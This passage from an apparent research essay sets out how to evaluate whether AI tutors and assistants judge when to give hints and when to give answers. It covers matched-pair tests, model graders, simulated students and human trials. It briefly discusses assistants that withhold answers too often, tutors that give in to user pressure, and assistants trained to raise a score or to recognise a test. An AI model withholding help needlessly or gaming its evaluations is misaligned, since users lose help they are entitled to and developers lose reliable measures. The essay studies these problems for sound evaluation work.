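A benchmark of only learning requests would give the first two assistants the same score and rank the third above both. The third and fourth are equally good at telling the requests apart, so their developers would need to change how readily the assistants give hints rather than teach them to read cues. The fourth has the lowest loss here because an unwanted hint does so much harm when someone has a deadline. If both mistakes had a loss of 6, the first assistant would do best.

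A small test can't measure d′ very precisely. With 100 pairs, a result of 1.37 has a plausible range of about 1.0 to 1.7, and with 1,000 pairs the range narrows to about 1.2 to 1.5. An assistant that equips every learner would have an infinite d′, so researchers usually add half a case to each count before calculating it.

The cues also have to vary, or a model could pass by reacting to the word "exam". One request might come from a teacher who needs exam statistics by five o'clock, and another from an office worker who wants to learn the repair before taking over a monthly report. The test should record clarifying questions and mixed replies, such as a fix with a short explanation, separately from hints and bare answers.

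#### Requests without a cue

Many real requests contain no cue, and no single reply is clearly right, but a developer can still look at the pattern of replies across many such requests. In the earlier example, about 15% of people who mentioned neither a course nor an exam wanted to learn. With that example's ordinary loss values, the expected loss is 0.8 for a mixed reply, 0.9 for an answer, 1.0 for a question and 2.55 for a hint. An assistant that often withholds the answer in these cases is therefore holding back too much, even if its d′ on the matched pairs is excellent.

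#### Long conversations

A person might mention the exam in their first message and type "fix this" in their second, tenth or thirtieth. Measuring d′ at each of these points would show how quickly the assistant loses track of the goal. This is a realistic worry because, in one study that Adak and colleagues cite, tutors instructed to suit a student's level drifted away from it over long conversations. The test also needs people whose goal changes. If the student writes, "The exam's over, I just need this for my report now", the assistant should stop giving hints. Without such cases, an assistant that kept teaching regardless would wrongly appear to remember the goal well.

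#### Pressure from the user

In a chat that Neagu and colleagues describe, a tutor gave hints until the student demanded the answer, then revealed it. Whether that was a mistake depends on who decided that the tutor should give only hints. An adult who asked for hints can change their mind, but a school's tutor should keep to the school's rule. A test can present the same demand in both settings, so that an assistant that always or never gives in would fail in one of them.

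#### Decisions

For decisions, the pairs can vary the person's values. For example, two people with the same savings, notice period and 60% chance of finding work in time ask whether to resign. One is only bored, and the other dreads every morning. If the assistant tells both to stay, it is probably supplying its own view of how much dread matters. Other requests could omit the person's priorities, to check that the assistant asks about them or makes its recommendation conditional on them.

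### Can a model grade the replies?

People could grade a few hundred replies, but a developer who tests every new version will want a model to do it. Grading errors can make an assistant look less discerning than it is. If the grader mistakes 20% of hints for answers and 10% of answers for hints, the assistant that equips 80% of learners and 30% of people with a deadline would appear to equip 66% and 31%, and its measured d′ would fall from 1.37 to 0.91.

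Errors of this size are realistic. On lessons that teachers had annotated, the grader for TutorMoments found 90% of the cases in which a tutor made the work easier, but only 55% of those in which a tutor demanded more. When several teachers commented on whether a moment called for support, they all agreed only 68% of the time. The matched pairs partly avoid this problem because the cue makes the right kind of help fairly obvious, but that also makes them easier than many real requests.

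A grader that knows which kind of reply is right may interpret an ambiguous reply as that kind. In TutorMoments, the grader knew whether the teachers thought the moment called for support or a challenge, which could exaggerate how well tutors adapted. In a matched test, the grader should see the question and the reply but not the cue, and the developer should first remove phrases that reveal the cue, such as "since your exam is on Thursday". The grader should judge whether the reply settles the problem, not whether it contains a phrase like "but you know best". Using a grader from a different company than the assistant's would reduce the risk that it favours replies in its own style.

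### How realistic are simulated students?

With a simulated student, researchers can replay the same lesson with ten different tutors, which they can't do with a real one. But *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) reports that hardly any research thoroughly checks how closely simulated students resemble real ones.

The main difficulty is that a capable model told to act like a struggling student tends to fall back on what it knows and on its habit of being helpful, which *StudentSim* (2026) calls the competence paradox. Teachers have also found these simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language. Zhang and colleagues gave their simulated student the complete transcript of the real lesson, including the real student's later mistakes, and it still succeeded unnaturally often. They therefore graded only the tutor's behaviour and drew no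 conclusions about learning.

Niousha and colleagues measured the gap by comparing the share of automatic tests that real and simulated students' programs passed. For GPT-5 instructed to act like a student, the average pass rate would have to shift by about 60 percentage points for its results to match the real ones. For smaller models trained on real students' work and a reconstruction of their reasoning, the figure was about 5 points on familiar problems. But a simulated student that succeeds as often as real students may still react differently to a hint.

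*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a valid simulation has to specify what the student knows and how that knowledge changes. When the simulation is used to test tutors, a more direct check would be to compare its results with those of a small trial with people. If both rank five assistants in the same order, the simulation is probably good enough to screen a sixth. If the rankings differ, making the simulated students talk more realistically won't fix the mismatch.

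### What only trials with people can show

*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) recommends asking separately whether the help students receive has changed and whether what they learn has changed. Matched requests can show only whether the help has changed. They can't show whether a hint taught anyone anything, whether people remembered it a month later, or whether they felt the assistant was managing them.

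A minimal trial could compare three assistants built on the same model. One always gives answers, another always gives hints, and the third chooses between the two. The researchers would also assign each person a goal at random. Half would know that their pay depends on a later test without AI, and half that it depends on producing correct figures by a deadline. All six groups would go through the same stages.

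| Stage | What people do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Take a short regression test without AI | Skill beforehand |
| Practice, 45 minutes | Repair and interpret scripts with their assistant | Speed and accuracy with help |
| Straight after practice | Rate statements such as "I could do this in my own way" | Felt autonomy |
| Same day | Solve new problems without AI, with pay for each correct answer | Skill and persistence |
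| Same day | Review 20 pieces of advice from the assistant, two of them wrong | Errors caught and good advice rejected |
| Four weeks later | Solve more new problems without AI | What they remember |

People rate their autonomy before the unassisted test, so that a bad result doesn't affect the rating. The planted errors come after the test, because otherwise people might learn them during practice. Only one piece of advice in ten is wrong, because frequent errors would make people wary. The researchers would have to correct both errors before anyone left. Paying for correct answers addresses a weakness in the trials by Liu and colleagues, in which people could skip problems without penalty. The researchers would also need supervision or screen recordings to stop people from using another chatbot on the tests.

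The assistant that chooses would succeed if its users with the learning goal did about as well on the final test as those who always got hints, and its users with the deadline produced figures about as quickly and accurately as those who always got answers. An average across all its users could hide a failure in either group. Its users should also report a strong sense of autonomy. They should catch at least as many planted errors as users of the other assistants without rejecting more good advice, in line with the measures of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis review.

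To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, the trial would need about 175 people in each group, or 1,050 in total. If a fifth of them didn't return after four weeks, it would have to start with about 1,300. Showing that two assistants are about equally good would take more people, about 310 in each group to rule out a shortfall of more than 0.2 standard deviations. A trial of this size is expensive compared with a benchmark, but modest for a company with millions of users. Trials can also run much longer. In one by Chung and colleagues, which Adak and colleagues describe, high-school students worked with an AI tutor for five months. Those whose exercises adapted to them did better on a final exam without AI than those given a fixed sequence.

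Decisions would need a separate trial. Researchers could ask people to rank what matters to them, then randomly assign each person an assistant that either recommends an option or only lists considerations. Afterwards, they could check whether each person's choice fitted their original ranking, and show them anything the assistant had left out. A change in the ranking wouldn't always be a bad sign, since a good conversation can change what someone thinks is important. Experimenting with bad advice on real resignations would be unethical, so a first trial should use a smaller choice, such as which evening course to take.

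### The cost of a single score

Once a developer trains an assistant to raise a score, the score becomes a worse guide to what it was supposed to measure. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against maximising their score, and Zhang and colleagues warn that optimising for isolated measures can narrow how tutors teach. TutorMoments already shows signs of this. When given guidance that described the tradeoff in the test, most models asked students to justify their answers about three to five times as often as the human tutors did. When a moment called for a challenge, these models mostly asked for a justification and seldom gave the student a harder problem or let them work alone.

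Averages can also hide serious weaknesses. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score of the 25 models in HumanAgencyBench, but the lowest for respecting people's values. A developer could instead set a minimum for each result and fail any assistant that missed one: d′ on the matched pairs, the share of hints when there is no cue, the accuracy of the answers, and performance in long conversations and under pressure. The developer should keep some of the requests out of training and reword them for each version, so that the assistant can't learn to recognise the test. The developer should also repeat the trial with people from time to time, because an assistant could meet every minimum with hints that teach people nothing.
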